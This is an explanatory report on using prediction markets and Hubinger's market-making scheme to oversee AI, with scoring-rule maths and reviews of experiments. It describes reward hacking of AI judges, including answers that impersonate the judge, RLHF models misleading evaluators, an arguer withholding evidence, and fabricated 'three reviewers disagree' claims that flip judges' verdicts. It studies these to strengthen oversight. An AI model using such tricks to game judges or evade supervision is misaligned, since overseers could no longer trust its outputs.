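# Markets among AI models as a way to oversee them, and what participation they need

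## What is a prediction market, and why use one to supervise AI?

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated claim turns out true, and observers read the price as a probability. Economists have mostly studied these markets for forecasting public events and company results, and the record is decent. The successes listed in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) include the Iowa Electronic Markets, which were more accurate than major opinion polls on US presidential elections in 451 of 591 comparisons, and markets inside Hewlett-Packard that beat the official sales forecast six times out of eight.

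Some AI safety researchers want to run markets like this with AI models as the traders. Their aim is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check directly. The models would bet on what a human judge, or some other process, will eventually conclude about an answer, and the supervisor would use the price to get information from the models.

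### Answers that look right

Ordinary training has trouble with such questions because it rewards approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict those ratings, and then they train the first model to get high scores from the second. Whether an answer is true affects this training only through the raters' opinion of it.

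In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, and compared their verdicts with known correct answers. After RLHF, people approved the output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, but its correctness barely changed. On passage questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators in one set-up accepted 41.0% of the earlier answers and 65.1% of the later ones. Experts with more time would probably do better, but few developers can afford to hire them at the scale training requires.

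Putting an AI judge in the rater's place does not obviously help. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on grade-school maths, with the approval of another model as the reward. The judge saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. One problem asked how many pictures three children drew altogether. The model worked out 5, 8 and 28, all correct, and then added them up to 31. The sum is 41, and the judge accepted 31. Anyone with a pencil can catch this, which is what makes it a useful test case: an answer key exists, so Wang could compare approval with accuracy. For one pairing of model and judge, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 0.57 to 0.91 over 150 training steps while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. With the answer key as the reward, the same model finished at 0.32. (With 200 test problems, that last gap is suggestive and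 no more.)

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw the same pattern in a much stronger model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, with a weaker model from the same family as judge. Reward kept rising as accuracy declined. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's answers contained commentary impersonating the judge or a critic.

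Supervisors can learn from experience which model to distrust if somebody tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When the experimenters revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people trusted consistently helpful assistants 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, which is the situation scalable oversight is about, the consistently wrong assistants persuaded people 48% of the time and the consistently helpful ones 38%.

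So the supervisor needs help, and other models are a natural source of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but also become better critics. It is difficult, though, to decide how to pay a critic who knows more than the person paying. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example. A buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance. A seller knows one fact that would raise the estimate to 40%, and a second that would then lower it to 20%. If the buyer pays according to how valuable the information seems on reading it, the seller earns more by leaving out the second fact. The buyer then believes 40% instead of 20%, even though everything the seller said was true.

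In a market, another trader who knows the second fact can make money by moving the estimate from 40% back to 20%, as long as the bet pays out based on a judgment that considers both facts.

### Contracts, prices and resolution

In the earlier example of the children's pictures, an operator could issue a contract that pays 1 if a judge rules the answer "31" wrong, and 0 otherwise. The judge's ruling is the resolution, the event or procedure that decides what a contract pays. The traders are AI models with accounts. The price is what the contract currently costs.

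*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) uses an election to explain how a price implies a probability. If a contract pays $1 when the Republican wins and trades at $0.30, the implied chance of a Republican win is roughly 30%. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects to make 20 cents on each contract bought at that price, and buying pushes the price up. A trader who thinks it is 10% sells, which pushes the price down. The price settles when nobody with money left to trade wants to move it.

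The result of an election settles the bets on it. Questions like "is this proof correct?" or "is this code safe?" often have no such result, so the oversight proposals have models bet on what a judge will conclude. The price is then a forecast of the judge's conclusion, and it is evidence about the truth only to the extent that the judge's conclusion is.

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers, which works badly when there are few traders, and a market on a single model's answer might have only a handful. An automated market maker avoids this problem because it is a program that always quotes a price and will take either side of a trade. Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,300 human forecasters to one kind of market or the other and compared their forecasts on 147 questions. The markets with an automated market maker produced more accurate forecasts, and their advantage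 looked largest on questions with few traders.

In the same study, however, markets were statistically tied with polls in which teams of forecasters stated probabilities and received accuracy scores. Much of the benefit could therefore come from the scoring rather than the trading, since the automated market maker in that experiment also had scoring built in.

### Paying for honest probabilities

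Suppose a supervisor asks a forecaster for a probability and later pays an amount equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. This scheme rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.80 expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 from reporting 0.80, but 0.80 from reporting 1.

Wen and colleagues deliberately used a payment with this property to discourage noncommittal answers. Their programming evaluators earned $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75%, $2 for "unsure", $2 for a wrong one at 75% and $1 for a wrong one at full confidence. Someone who was 60% sure would earn an average of $5.80 by claiming full confidence and $3.20 by claiming 75%. The researchers warn readers not to treat the resulting confidence figures as probabilities.

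A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting its real belief. The best-known example is the logarithmic rule, which pays the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to whatever happened. If the forecaster believes *p* and reports *r*, the expected score and its slope are:

E(r) = p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)

E′(r) = p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r = p

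The curve bends downward everywhere, so that point is the maximum. A forecaster who believes 0.80 expects a score of −0.50 from reporting 0.80, −0.69 from reporting 0.50 and −0.93 from reporting 0.99. Scores under this rule are never positive, but an operator can add a constant without changing the incentive. Overconfident reports score so badly because the logarithm falls steeply as the reported probability of the actual outcome approaches zero.

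### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Hanson's design lets a crowd share one scoring rule. The operator posts an opening probability, and anyone may replace the current probability with a new one. When the question resolves, the trader who made each change receives the score of the new probability and pays the score of the one it replaced. Under the logarithmic version, called the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a trader who moves the probability of the eventual outcome from *p* to *p′* has a net payoff of b ln(p′/p), where *b* is a scale the operator chooses.

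Traders usually meet it in another form, as a shop that sells contracts. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, set out the equivalence. Let qᵢ be the number of contracts sold so far on outcome i. The market maker keeps track of a cost function:

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

A purchase costs the amount by which it raises C. The price of outcome i is e^(qᵢ/b) divided by the sum inside the logarithm, so the prices add up to 1. The liquidity parameter *b* sets how much money it takes to move the prices.

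Now let a trader loose on the pictures contract, with b = 100 and nothing sold yet, so that "ruled wrong" and "ruled right" both stand at 0.50. The trader has redone the addition and knows that 31 is wrong. But the bet is on the judge, who might miss the slip, so the trader puts the chance of a "wrong" ruling at 0.80. It should buy until the price reaches 0.80:

- The price is 0.80 when e^(q/100) = 4, so the trader buys 100 ln 4, or about 139 contracts.
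- They cost 100 ln(4 + 1) − 100 ln(1 + 1) = 100 ln 2.5, or about 92.
- The expected payout is 0.8 × 139, or about 111, for an expected profit of about 19.

If the judge rules the answer wrong, the trader gains 47. If not, it loses the whole 92. The scoring-rule version gives the same numbers, as 100 ln(0.8/0.5) and 100 ln(0.2/0.5). If the trader stopped at a price of 0.70, its expected profit would fall to about 17, and if it overshot to 0.90, to about 15.

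Suppose a second trader has less faith in the judge and moves the price back down to 0.60. If the judge rules "wrong", this trader loses 29, the first gains 47, and the operator pays the difference, 18. That equals 100 ln(0.6/0.5), which depends only on the opening and closing prices, however many traders took part. The operator loses the most when the closing price is 1 on the outcome that occurs, and that loss is b ln 2, about 69 here (b ln n with n outcomes). The operator's loss is a subsidy that buys information, and its maximum is known in advance. The subsidy also gives informed traders a reason to take part. In an unsubsidised betting market, one trader's gain is another's loss, and Hanson points out that taking part seems irrational for most people.

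The honesty result depends on three conditions. The trader must care only about expected money, since a cautious one would stop short of 0.80. It must also treat each trade as its last, because a trader who plans to come back might gain by misleading the others first. Wang and Yu call the incentive myopic, meaning that it covers only the reward for the current step. Finally, the trader must have 92 to spend.

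### One arguer or many traders

Two different designs are called markets among models. In Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, one model (the predictor) forecasts what a judge will think at the end, while another (the arguer) writes arguments meant to shift that forecast. The forecast serves as the market price, but it comes from a single model rather than from many traders.

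The other design is a market in the everyday sense, with many traders and limited budgets. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents $100 each to trade through an LMSR with b = 100. The agents traded for three rounds on each of 50 questions and kept their winnings from one question to the next, so accurate agents came to have more influence on the price. By a rule of thumb, an agent whose confidence exceeded the price spent a share of its wealth equal to the gap, up to 95%. An agent with $100 that puts the probability at 0.80 when the price is 0.50 therefore spends $30, which raises the price only to about 0.63. The experiment settled its bets with an answer key, which an oversight market would have to replace with something else.

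The designs also differ in what they produce, since an arguer gives a judge arguments to read and weigh, while a crowd of traders may produce only a number. That number can, however, draw on more than one source of knowledge.

This report compares prediction markets with two related methods. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to related questions contradict each other. For example, the probabilities it gives to a claim and to the claim's negation should add up to 1.

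A prediction market needs enough independent traders, informed traders with enough money to move the price, and profits that cover the cost of checking answers. If ten copies of one model all misread the question, they will push the price to the same wrong value. At *b* = 100, a trader with $30 cannot move the price from 0.50 to 0.80 however good its reasons, while a mistaken trader with much more money can move it well past 0.80. The trader in the example expects to make $19, so it has no reason to check the answer if checking costs more than that. Doubling *b* doubles the expected profit to about $39, but the operator could then lose as much as $139, and the trader needs $183 to make the full trade.

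## How does a model learn to predict where a judge will end up?

In Hubinger's proposal, *AI safety via market making*, the predictor has to forecast an opinion that doesn't exist yet: what a judge will think after reading every argument another model can find. For a yes-or-no question, one run of training goes like this:

1. The predictor reads the question and gives a probability that the judge will end up answering yes.
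2. The arguer writes something meant to move that forecast as far as possible, in either direction. It can query the predictor while it does so.
3. The predictor reads the question again, together with the new argument, and gives a new forecast.
4. The two models repeat steps 2 and 3 until the forecast stops changing or they reach a limit on rounds.
5. The judge, a human in Hubinger's version, reads the question with all the arguments and gives a final probability.

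The judge does one piece of work per question, and only during training. Afterwards the operator throws the arguer away and puts new questions to the predictor alone. (Hubinger doubts that the arguer would be much use by then, since the predictor keeps absorbing whatever it has to say.)

### The two losses

Call the forecast in round t pₜ, and call the judge's final probability J. Training adjusts each model to make its own loss small:

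Predictor's loss in round t: −J ln pₜ − (1 − J) ln(1 − pₜ)

Arguer's loss in round t: −|pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

The predictor's loss is the negative of the logarithmic score, so it is smallest when pₜ equals J. The target is J in every round, including the first, when the predictor has seen no arguments. The operator can therefore use the predictor on its own later, because it has learned to forecast the judge's final position before any arguments are made. The arguer does best when the next forecast is far from the current one, in either direction. In the last round, J takes the place of the next forecast.

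In the earlier example of the children's pictures, the counts were 5, 8 and 28, and a model added them up to 31. The question is whether 31 is wrong. The forecasts here are invented.

| Round | Forecast | Argument | Next forecast | Predictor's loss | Arguer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 5 + 8 = 13, and 13 + 28 = 41 | 0.90 | 1.16 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 | The 28 is a slip for 18, and 5 + 8 + 18 = 31 | 0.80 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
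| 3 | 0.80 | Redoing the third child's count gives 28 again | 0.95 (the judge) | 0.29 | −0.15 |

The predictor's first forecast is low because it predicts that the judge will miss the slip, and this gives it a loss of 1.16. Even a perfect forecast of 0.95 would have a loss of 0.20, because the judge keeps a little doubt. The second argument is false, but the arguer still receives a reward for making it, and then a larger one for refuting it.

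After many questions like this, the predictor should learn that somebody always points out a bad sum, and that the story about 18 fails when checked. Its first prediction is then near 0.95 and barely changes when the arguer tries the story again, so the arguer earns almost nothing on the question, which is what Hubinger wants.

The predictor's loss is linear in J, so if the judge's final view varies from run to run, the best forecast is the average of those views. A forecast of 0.50 can therefore mean either that the judge will end up undecided or that the judge will end up certain of one answer that the predictor can't identify in advance. This averaging matters for several of the objections to the scheme.

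### Why a stable forecast might mean something

Hubinger got the idea from a trader who can tamper with the event. Suppose a contract trades at price p, and a trader with a small budget B can do something that changes the event's probability to p′. If p′ is higher, the trader spends the budget on B/p contracts, each of which is now worth p′. If p′ is lower, the trader buys B/(1 − p) contracts on the opposite outcome, each now worth 1 − p′. The expected profit per unit of money spent is:

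(p′ − p)/p when the probability rises

(p − p′)/(1 − p) when it falls

Both grow with the distance between p and p′, so on either side the trader picks whichever action moves the probability furthest. If such a trader is active and the price is still p, then presumably no remaining action would be profitable. The price is then roughly the probability the event would have after all the tampering, even if nobody has tampered.

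Trying to influence the outcome is usually an abuse in a betting market, but this scheme depends on it. If the event is "the judge says yes", models influence it by making arguments. A stable price is then a forecast of what the judge would think after hearing everything relevant, which Hubinger describes as a kind of reflective equilibrium.

The analogy between the arguer and a trader is a bit loose. At a price of 0.80, an argument that raises the probability to 0.95 returns 19% on the trader's money, while one that lowers it to 0.65 returns 75%. The arguer's training reward is 0.15 in both cases. A real trader would therefore have a much stronger reason to argue against a confident consensus than Hubinger's arguer does.

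This arguer's inability to move the forecast also doesn't show that no argument could. Even with a perfect arguer, Hubinger's reasoning only covers a single further argument. If a proof needs two parts that don't fit into one message, and neither part impresses the judge alone, an arguer that looks one step ahead has no reason to write the first part.

### Questions with open answers

A yes-or-no oracle that gives no explanations isn't very useful, especially as it will get some answers wrong. Hubinger therefore extends the scheme to questions whose answer can be any text. The predictor assigns a probability to every answer the judge might write, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the answer the judge wrote.

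The arguer's reward becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new forecast from the old one, a standard measure of how badly the old forecast predicts the new one. It is the sum, over all possible answers, of the new probability times ln(new/old). If the predictor gives 0.70 to "31", 0.20 to "41" and 0.10 to everything else, and one argument changes these to 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the arguer receives a reward of 1.19.

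This reward has no upper limit, whereas a single argument in the yes-or-no version can earn at most 1. If "41" had started at 0.001, its rise to 0.90 alone would have contributed 6.1. The arguer earns the most by raising the probability of answers that the predictor had rated very unlikely. This is good when such an answer is right, but it also gives the arguer a strong incentive to look for any outlandish claim the judge can be persuaded to believe.

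### Catching lies, and watching the predictor

In the example, the arguer's second argument was false, and its third had to correct it. Hubinger plans to make such corrections reliable through cross-examination. Each argument comes with a frozen copy of the arguer from when it wrote that argument. In the next round, the arguer can question that copy, look for contradictions, or inspect its internal workings with whatever transparency tools exist.

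If a later copy finds a lie and exposes it to the judge, the forecast should return to about where it was before the lie. The copy earns a large reward for moving the forecast that far. Over time, the predictor should learn that lies get caught and stop changing its forecast in response to them, so lying will earn no reward. This argument covers only lies that a later copy can catch, which Hubinger hopes is all of them.

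Cross-examination does nothing about the predictor, which is the model people would use. So Hubinger adds a second term to the predictor's loss, equal to the judge's estimate of the probability that the predictor is looking beyond the current step. The judge can use the predictor as an assistant when making this estimate. The arguer's loss gets a similar term, again estimated by the judge with the predictor's help.

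This means the predictor helps to audit itself, and its help would be of little use if it were already deceptive. To avoid this, Hubinger proposes that the judge check the predictor throughout training and penalise the first signs of planning ahead, before they can grow into deception. For that to work, the training questions must include plenty about oversight, early enough for the predictor to become good at helping with it in time, and nobody knows how early that is.

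### Why the models must not plan ahead

The scheme fails unless both models are myopic, meaning they ignore rewards beyond the current step. An arguer that maximizes its total reward over a whole run can gain by presenting mixed evidence in pieces. Splitting an argument whose pieces all point the same way gains nothing, since ten moves of 0.06 add up to the same 0.60.

Suppose the arguer holds many small facts, each as likely to push the forecast up by 0.05 as down by 0.05. Starting from 0.50, the forecast takes 100 facts on average to reach 0 or 1. An arguer that releases them one at a time earns 100 × 0.05 = 5 on average, while one that releases them all at once earns 0.50. An arguer that maximizes its total over the whole run will therefore release facts slowly, and may run out of rounds before it reaches the important ones. An arguer that maximizes only what it earns from the next forecast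 will release everything at once.

An older scheme by Katja Grace, "How to buy a truth from a liar", has a similar weakness, which eventually led Paul Christiano to judge it untenable. Hubinger thinks needing myopia is more of an advantage than a flaw.

Hubinger's case depends on two versions of myopia. Per-episode myopia means that a model cares only about its reward on the current question. Debate needs at least this much, because a debater that cared about later questions might behave well in training to get deployed and misbehave afterwards. Per-step myopia is stricter and means that the model cares only about its next move. Hubinger thinks the stricter condition is easier to check, because an overseer only has to find out whether the model plans over several steps at all, rather than whether its planning stops at the end of the question.

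That is plausible but probably too optimistic for language models. Writing a long argument requires multi-step planning, since a good first paragraph prepares for the fifth. An overseer would have to distinguish planning within an argument from planning across arguments, which again requires finding where the planning stops.

The predictor has to be myopic too. Its forecasts can influence the opinion they predict, for instance when the judge reads an argument that includes them. A predictor that planned around this could nudge the judge towards opinions that are easy to predict.

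### Shah's coins

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised the most serious technical objection in the comments on Hubinger's post. In his example, someone flips many coins, and the question is how many came up heads. Both models can see every coin, but the judge can look at only one per argument and counts each unseen coin as half a head.

Suppose 520 of 1,000 coins are heads and there is room for ten arguments. If the arguer reveals coins at random, each one moves the judge's estimate of the number of heads by 0.5, up for heads and down for tails. The predictor's target is the judge's final answer, which averages 500.2 after ten random coins. So a well-trained predictor outputs 500, even though it has access to the correct answer of 520. The arguer keeps earning nearly 0.5 per round because the predictor can't predict which coin comes next.

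One problem is that ten coins aren't enough to inform this judge. Shah suspected, though less confidently, that the scheme would go wrong even if the arguer could reveal every coin. If the arguer always revealed everything, the predictor would give the true answer at the start, its prediction would never change, and the arguer would earn zero. The arguer could do better by sometimes staying silent.

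Hubinger replied that an arguer which stays silent to keep the predictor uncertain is not myopic. Shah disagreed, since the arguer benefits from the silence in the same step. Hubinger then narrowed his definition of a myopic arguer to one that takes the predictor as given and picks the best next move against it, without considering how its own habits shaped the predictor's training. He compared this to causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its action causes and ignores what the action reveals about other things.

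A small version of the example suggests that Shah's worry survives the narrower definition. Take ten coins, six of them heads, and ten arguments. Nine coins are on the table, the last one is a head, and the judge's estimate stands at 5.5. A predictor that expects full disclosure is already forecasting 6:

- If the arguer shows the last coin, the judge says 6 and the arguer earns nothing.
- If it withholds the coin, the judge says 5.5 and the arguer earns 0.5.

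So the arguer withholds the coin, treating the predictor's current forecast as fixed. Once the predictor has learned to expect this and forecasts 5.5, the arguer earns 0.5 by showing the coin instead. The arguer's best move is always the one the predictor doesn't expect. If the arguer ends up showing the coin half the time, the predictor settles on 5.75.

An error of a quarter of a coin is harmless, and an operator could add spare rounds. But the reward itself creates an incentive to surprise the predictor, and even complete short-sightedness would not remove it.

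Shah also asked how to train an arguer to be myopic in Hubinger's sense. Hubinger suggested ordinary policy-gradient training (which makes rewarded actions more likely) because it at least doesn't discourage this kind of myopia. He would add cross-examination and the oversight term to encourage it, but said that whether this would work was "still pretty unknown". Shah thought the scheme would fail here, and guessed that in the coin example it would miss the truth even with unlimited data and model capacity.

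Hubinger later wrote up proofs about which problems various oversight schemes, including this one, could solve in principle. The proofs assume that models have reached the best possible loss. Shah, summarising them in the Alignment Newsletter, thought they were worth having but noted that real models won't reach that loss. The coin example raises doubt about whether training even moves models towards it.

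### Does the judge's opinion ever settle?

Shah made the point more general. If, for every answer, the arguer can say something that moves the judge to a different one, then no fixed pair of strategies is stable, even when the judge starts from the truth. He imagined a list of 100 numbers that add up to about 1,000. The arguer chooses two of the largest, 20 and 30, but tells the judge that it picked them at random and that the total must therefore be about 2,500.

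Hubinger replied that a counterargument should exist, for example one that tells the judge to follow a stricter procedure that leads to the correct answer. If the counterargument changes the judge's mind back, the predictor will learn to ignore the trick, and the trick will no longer be rewarded. Shah answered that this works only if all the necessary arguments fit into what the judge reads.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, measured how easily nine language models changed their verdicts when acting as judges. The tasks included rating the safety of answers and telling human writing from AI writing. The researchers recorded each judge's first verdict and then argued against it for ten turns. When they repeated the same mild challenge, such as an expression of doubt, about 80% of verdicts held, and few changed after the second turn. When another language model tailored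 each challenge to the conversation so far, about 80% of verdicts survived the first turn, but the share fell with every later turn and ended near 50%.

An operator who saw only the mild challenges would have concluded that the judges' opinions had settled after two turns, but against the better persuader they still hadn't settled after ten. Similarly, a forecast in Hubinger's scheme is stable only relative to the arguer that produced it, and almost any forecast will look stable if that arguer is weak.

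The experiment is harsher than market making in one way, because the persuader always argued against the first verdict and nobody argued for it. Hubinger's arguer would have a reason to switch sides as soon as the forecast moved. The researchers also chose difficult, borderline items, although the adaptive persuader did about as well on the one dataset where they tried an unfiltered sample. They didn't test humans.

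Items on which the nine judges disagreed before any pressure were the most likely to flip later, with an average rank correlation of 0.59 in absolute value. This gives an operator an easy warning sign. They could poll several judges first and be suspicious of a stable price on any item where the judges disagree.

### A judge who stops reading

Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that the forecast can also stabilize for a bad reason. Suppose the arguer's first message persuades the judge of something far from the current forecast and also convinces the judge to read nothing else. The arguer gets its large reward, and every later forecast equals the judge's final view. This looks like perfect convergence, but it happens only because the judge has stopped reading arguments.

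Cross-examination can't help here, because the judge never sees the correction. The operator could require the judge to read everything, but a message saying that all later messages are lies might still lead the judge to dismiss the correction. Ofer noted that debate has this problem as well. It is a plausible problem, since the model that Kenton and colleagues trained against an AI judge came to fill its answers with text impersonating the judge.

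### Questions that take centuries

Wei Dai, who also commented on the post, asked what would happen with a question that takes far longer to settle than anything in training. His example was an educated person in 1690 who is asked, "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" People have argued about it for centuries since and are still nowhere near the end of the relevant arguments.

What the predictor learns depends on when training runs stop. If every run ends after a fixed number of rounds, it learns to forecast the judge's opinion at that point. On a hard question, that opinion may be close to random and depend mostly on the judge's background and psychology. This would be less of a problem if judges stayed unsure until they had heard enough, but most people don't.

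Hubinger said he had the other rule in mind, where a run continues until the forecast stops changing. The operator then has to discard questions that don't settle within the time available, so the predictor is never trained on very slow ones. Suppose every training question settles within 50 rounds. A predictor that forecasts the judge's eventual opinion and one that forecasts the opinion after round 50 will have identical losses on all of them. Training therefore can't distinguish the two predictors, even though they differ on the slower questions Dai was asking about.

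Hubinger didn't claim to know which one would come out of training, but he guessed that simply scaling up current methods would produce a deceptive model. He thought a non-deceptive model would probably pursue some odd proxy. If the model did try to report the judge's opinion after some number of steps, he expected it to report something like a weighted average of the judge's opinions at different stopping times.

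Dai worried more about decisions that can't wait, such as whether to join an AI-run system of government. Hubinger preferred to avoid irreversible decisions for as long as possible, but admitted this might not be possible. He also hoped that more capable models would help, provided someone finds a way to get them to report honestly what they know, which is roughly the problem market making is meant to solve.

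### When false arguments win

Even if training works, the judge reads everything, and the question settles, the predictor only predicts what the judge will believe after all the arguments, and the judge may still be wrong. Hubinger concedes that some false arguments may convince people more than any true one does, even after they have heard every rebuttal. He thinks market making probably handles this problem better than debate because it isn't limited to two sides, but says he doesn't believe this very strongly.

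The Meta experiment has some evidence on persuasion towards error. Where the researchers had correct labels, 70% of the verdict changes that the adaptive persuader caused were away from the correct answer, compared with between 56% and 63% for the scripted challenges. The 70% doesn't show that false arguments are stronger than true ones, because a judge who starts with the right verdict can only flip to a wrong one. If the judges began with mostly correct verdicts, a persuader that was equally good at arguing for truth and falsehood would also cause mostly harmful flips.

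More worryingly, the most effective scripted challenge in *Jagged Judges* was a made-up claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed with the verdict, which cut the share of surviving verdicts to about 73% in a single turn. The claim contains no reasoning about the item. An arguer rewarded for moving judges would quickly find tricks like this, and the scheme would then depend on a later argument to expose them. A judge could dismiss the claim at once if it had a record of the real reviewers, but otherwise it would have to decide which message to trust.

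### Two models and a judge

This market needs only one debater, one forecaster and one judge. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, classifies it as a variant of debate in which the debater tries to change the judge's belief as much as possible. The debater has no account, so a lack of money can't stop it from making a good argument, as it can stop a trader with only $30 from making a good trade. The operator has to supply computing and the judge's time.

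Competition between arguments over successive rounds takes the place of competition among a crowd. In the pictures example, the claim about 18 misled the judge in round 2 but lost its effect in round 3, with the same model arguing both sides. This can work if the model can find the flaw in its own most effective misleading argument and has enough rounds left to do so. The judge must also be able to recognise the better argument when it sees both.

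The scheme can't supply knowledge that neither model has. In a crowd, the trader who moves the price may be the only one who knows some fact. Here, if the arguer doesn't know it, nobody brings it up, and the forecast doesn't change, just as if the fact didn't exist. The problem gets worse when the same model plays both roles, as in *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025), which tested a version of the scheme with no human judge. An arguer that misreads the third child's count as 18 will find no error in 31, and a predictor with the same weakness won't predict an objection.

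## What happened when language models tried it?

The first implementation was a course project, *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024). It is a code notebook in which freely downloadable language models play Hubinger's predictor and arguer. The notebook doesn't train the models, and Holmes calls it a toy that falls short of evaluating the scheme, but it does show that ordinary models can follow the rules.

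In November 2025, Gho and colleagues tested whether the exchange makes answers more accurate. They also did no training, and instead prompted two copies of one model to play the two roles. The predictor gave a claim, its reasoning and a number between 0 and 1. The arguer could write one sentence to move that number as far as possible "without making up information". The predictor then answered again, taking the arguments so far into account.

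In one sample prompt, the question is whether it was wrong to use dishwashing liquid to clean the dishes. The predictor has already answered 0.0, meaning certainly not, so the arguer can change that answer only by arguing that it was morally wrong.

A run ended after ten forecasts, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of each other. This is a loose test of agreement, since forecasts of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.60 would pass even though the answer switched from no to yes. The paper doesn't report how many runs passed the test.

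### Gains, mostly for one family

Gho and colleagues tried sixteen models: five from OpenAI, seven from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and four from Meta's Llama 3 family. The questions came from five tests with known answers. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, Scruples collects everyday moral dilemmas from online advice forums, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 covers general knowledge. The other two are parts of a test called ETHICS, one on basic moral intuitions and one on justice. For each model, the researchers compared the accuracy of its last answers with that of its first. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

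| Test | OpenAI | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.74 | +6.08 | +5.00 |
| Scruples | +1.19 | +6.05 | +1.14 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +0.99 | +6.67 | +0.89 |
| ETHICS, intuitions | +1.77 | +6.05 | +0.66 |
| ETHICS, justice | −0.31 | +9.99 | −0.86 |

(The paper prints −1.00 for OpenAI's models on justice, but its individual results average −0.31.)

Results varied a lot around the averages. On TruthfulQA, the Qwen model with 8 billion parameters gained 13.7 points and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lost 0.9. Most of the Llama family's gain came from its largest model, which gained 17.0 points, while the other three gained about 1.0 on average. Qwen models improved in 33 of 35 cases. The other two families improved in 25 of 45, close to what coin flips would give, and the paper has no error bars to help separate small gains from noise.

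Gho and colleagues think medium-sized models benefit most, because small ones can't use the arguments and large ones have fewer mistakes left to fix or are overconfident in their first answer. Averaged over the five tests, the Qwen gains do rise from almost nothing at 0.6 billion parameters to 14.0 points at 8 billion, then fall to 4.0 at 32 billion, but they rise again to 6.5 at 235 billion. The Llama results don't fit this pattern, since the largest model gained most. If the pattern is real, it is somewhat discouraging for oversight, which is mainly needed for the strongest models, though harder questions might leave those models more room to improve.

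### What the gains could mean

One encouraging reading of the Qwen results is that one-sentence arguments from a copy of the same model push it towards the truth on balance. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and then changes its answer on one question in ten, whether or not it was right. It spoils seven correct answers and fixes three wrong ones, so its score falls to 66. A model that starts above 50% and still improves must therefore have changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

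The paper gives only net changes, though, without the starting accuracies. A gain of 14 points could mean that, per 100 questions, 14 wrong answers were corrected and no right ones spoiled, or that 30 were corrected and 16 spoiled. The difference matters a lot to an operator, because in the second case the arguer has persuaded the predictor to abandon many correct answers.

The gain might also come from answering a second time. In a later experiment, Begin and colleagues asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to revise its own answers for three rounds with no arguer, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. The Llama model of that size in the market-making experiment lost only 0.6 points, so the arguer may have helped there, though the set-ups differ too much to be sure. The large gains were in the Qwen family, which its developers trained to reason at length, so a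 second attempt could help it more. Gho and colleagues could test this by rerunning the Qwen models without an arguer. That would take little computing, since their whole experiment took about 80 hours on data-centre GPUs.

A bigger problem is that the experiment has no judge. The researchers asked the predictor whether the action was wrong, whereas in Hubinger's scheme it would predict what a judge will eventually conclude. The number it gives is therefore its own opinion after hearing the other model's arguments. The researchers used the answer key to measure accuracy, but the key had no effect on either model.

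A third model could serve as the judge, but it might not behave as a person would. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided the same cases as a group of human judges. The model followed the law more strictly than the judges did, and its decisions resembled those of students. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that the effect of debate on weaker model judges ranged from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy. A predictor that forecasts a model judge well could still be poor at forecasting a human.

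Because nobody trained the models on the two losses, the experiment also doesn't test most of the objections to Hubinger's proposal. Shah feared that the arguer would learn to surprise the predictor, but an arguer that has only read a prompt has had no chance to learn this or to discover which tricks work. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith on both sides and did not explore deceptive behaviour.

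They also acknowledge that the predictor and arguer were always identical, which makes shared mistakes likely. Begin and colleagues (some of them from the same team) later measured how often copies of one model make the same mistakes.

The paper reports that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but it gives no table or set-up for the comparison. Its conclusion adds that debate produced larger relative gains in some configurations. These results are not a sound reason to prefer either method.

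### Betting on other models' answers

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) put play money at stake for models. Six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three others (Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) then predicted which of the six had answered each question correctly. They saw the question and a short description of each answering model, but not its name.

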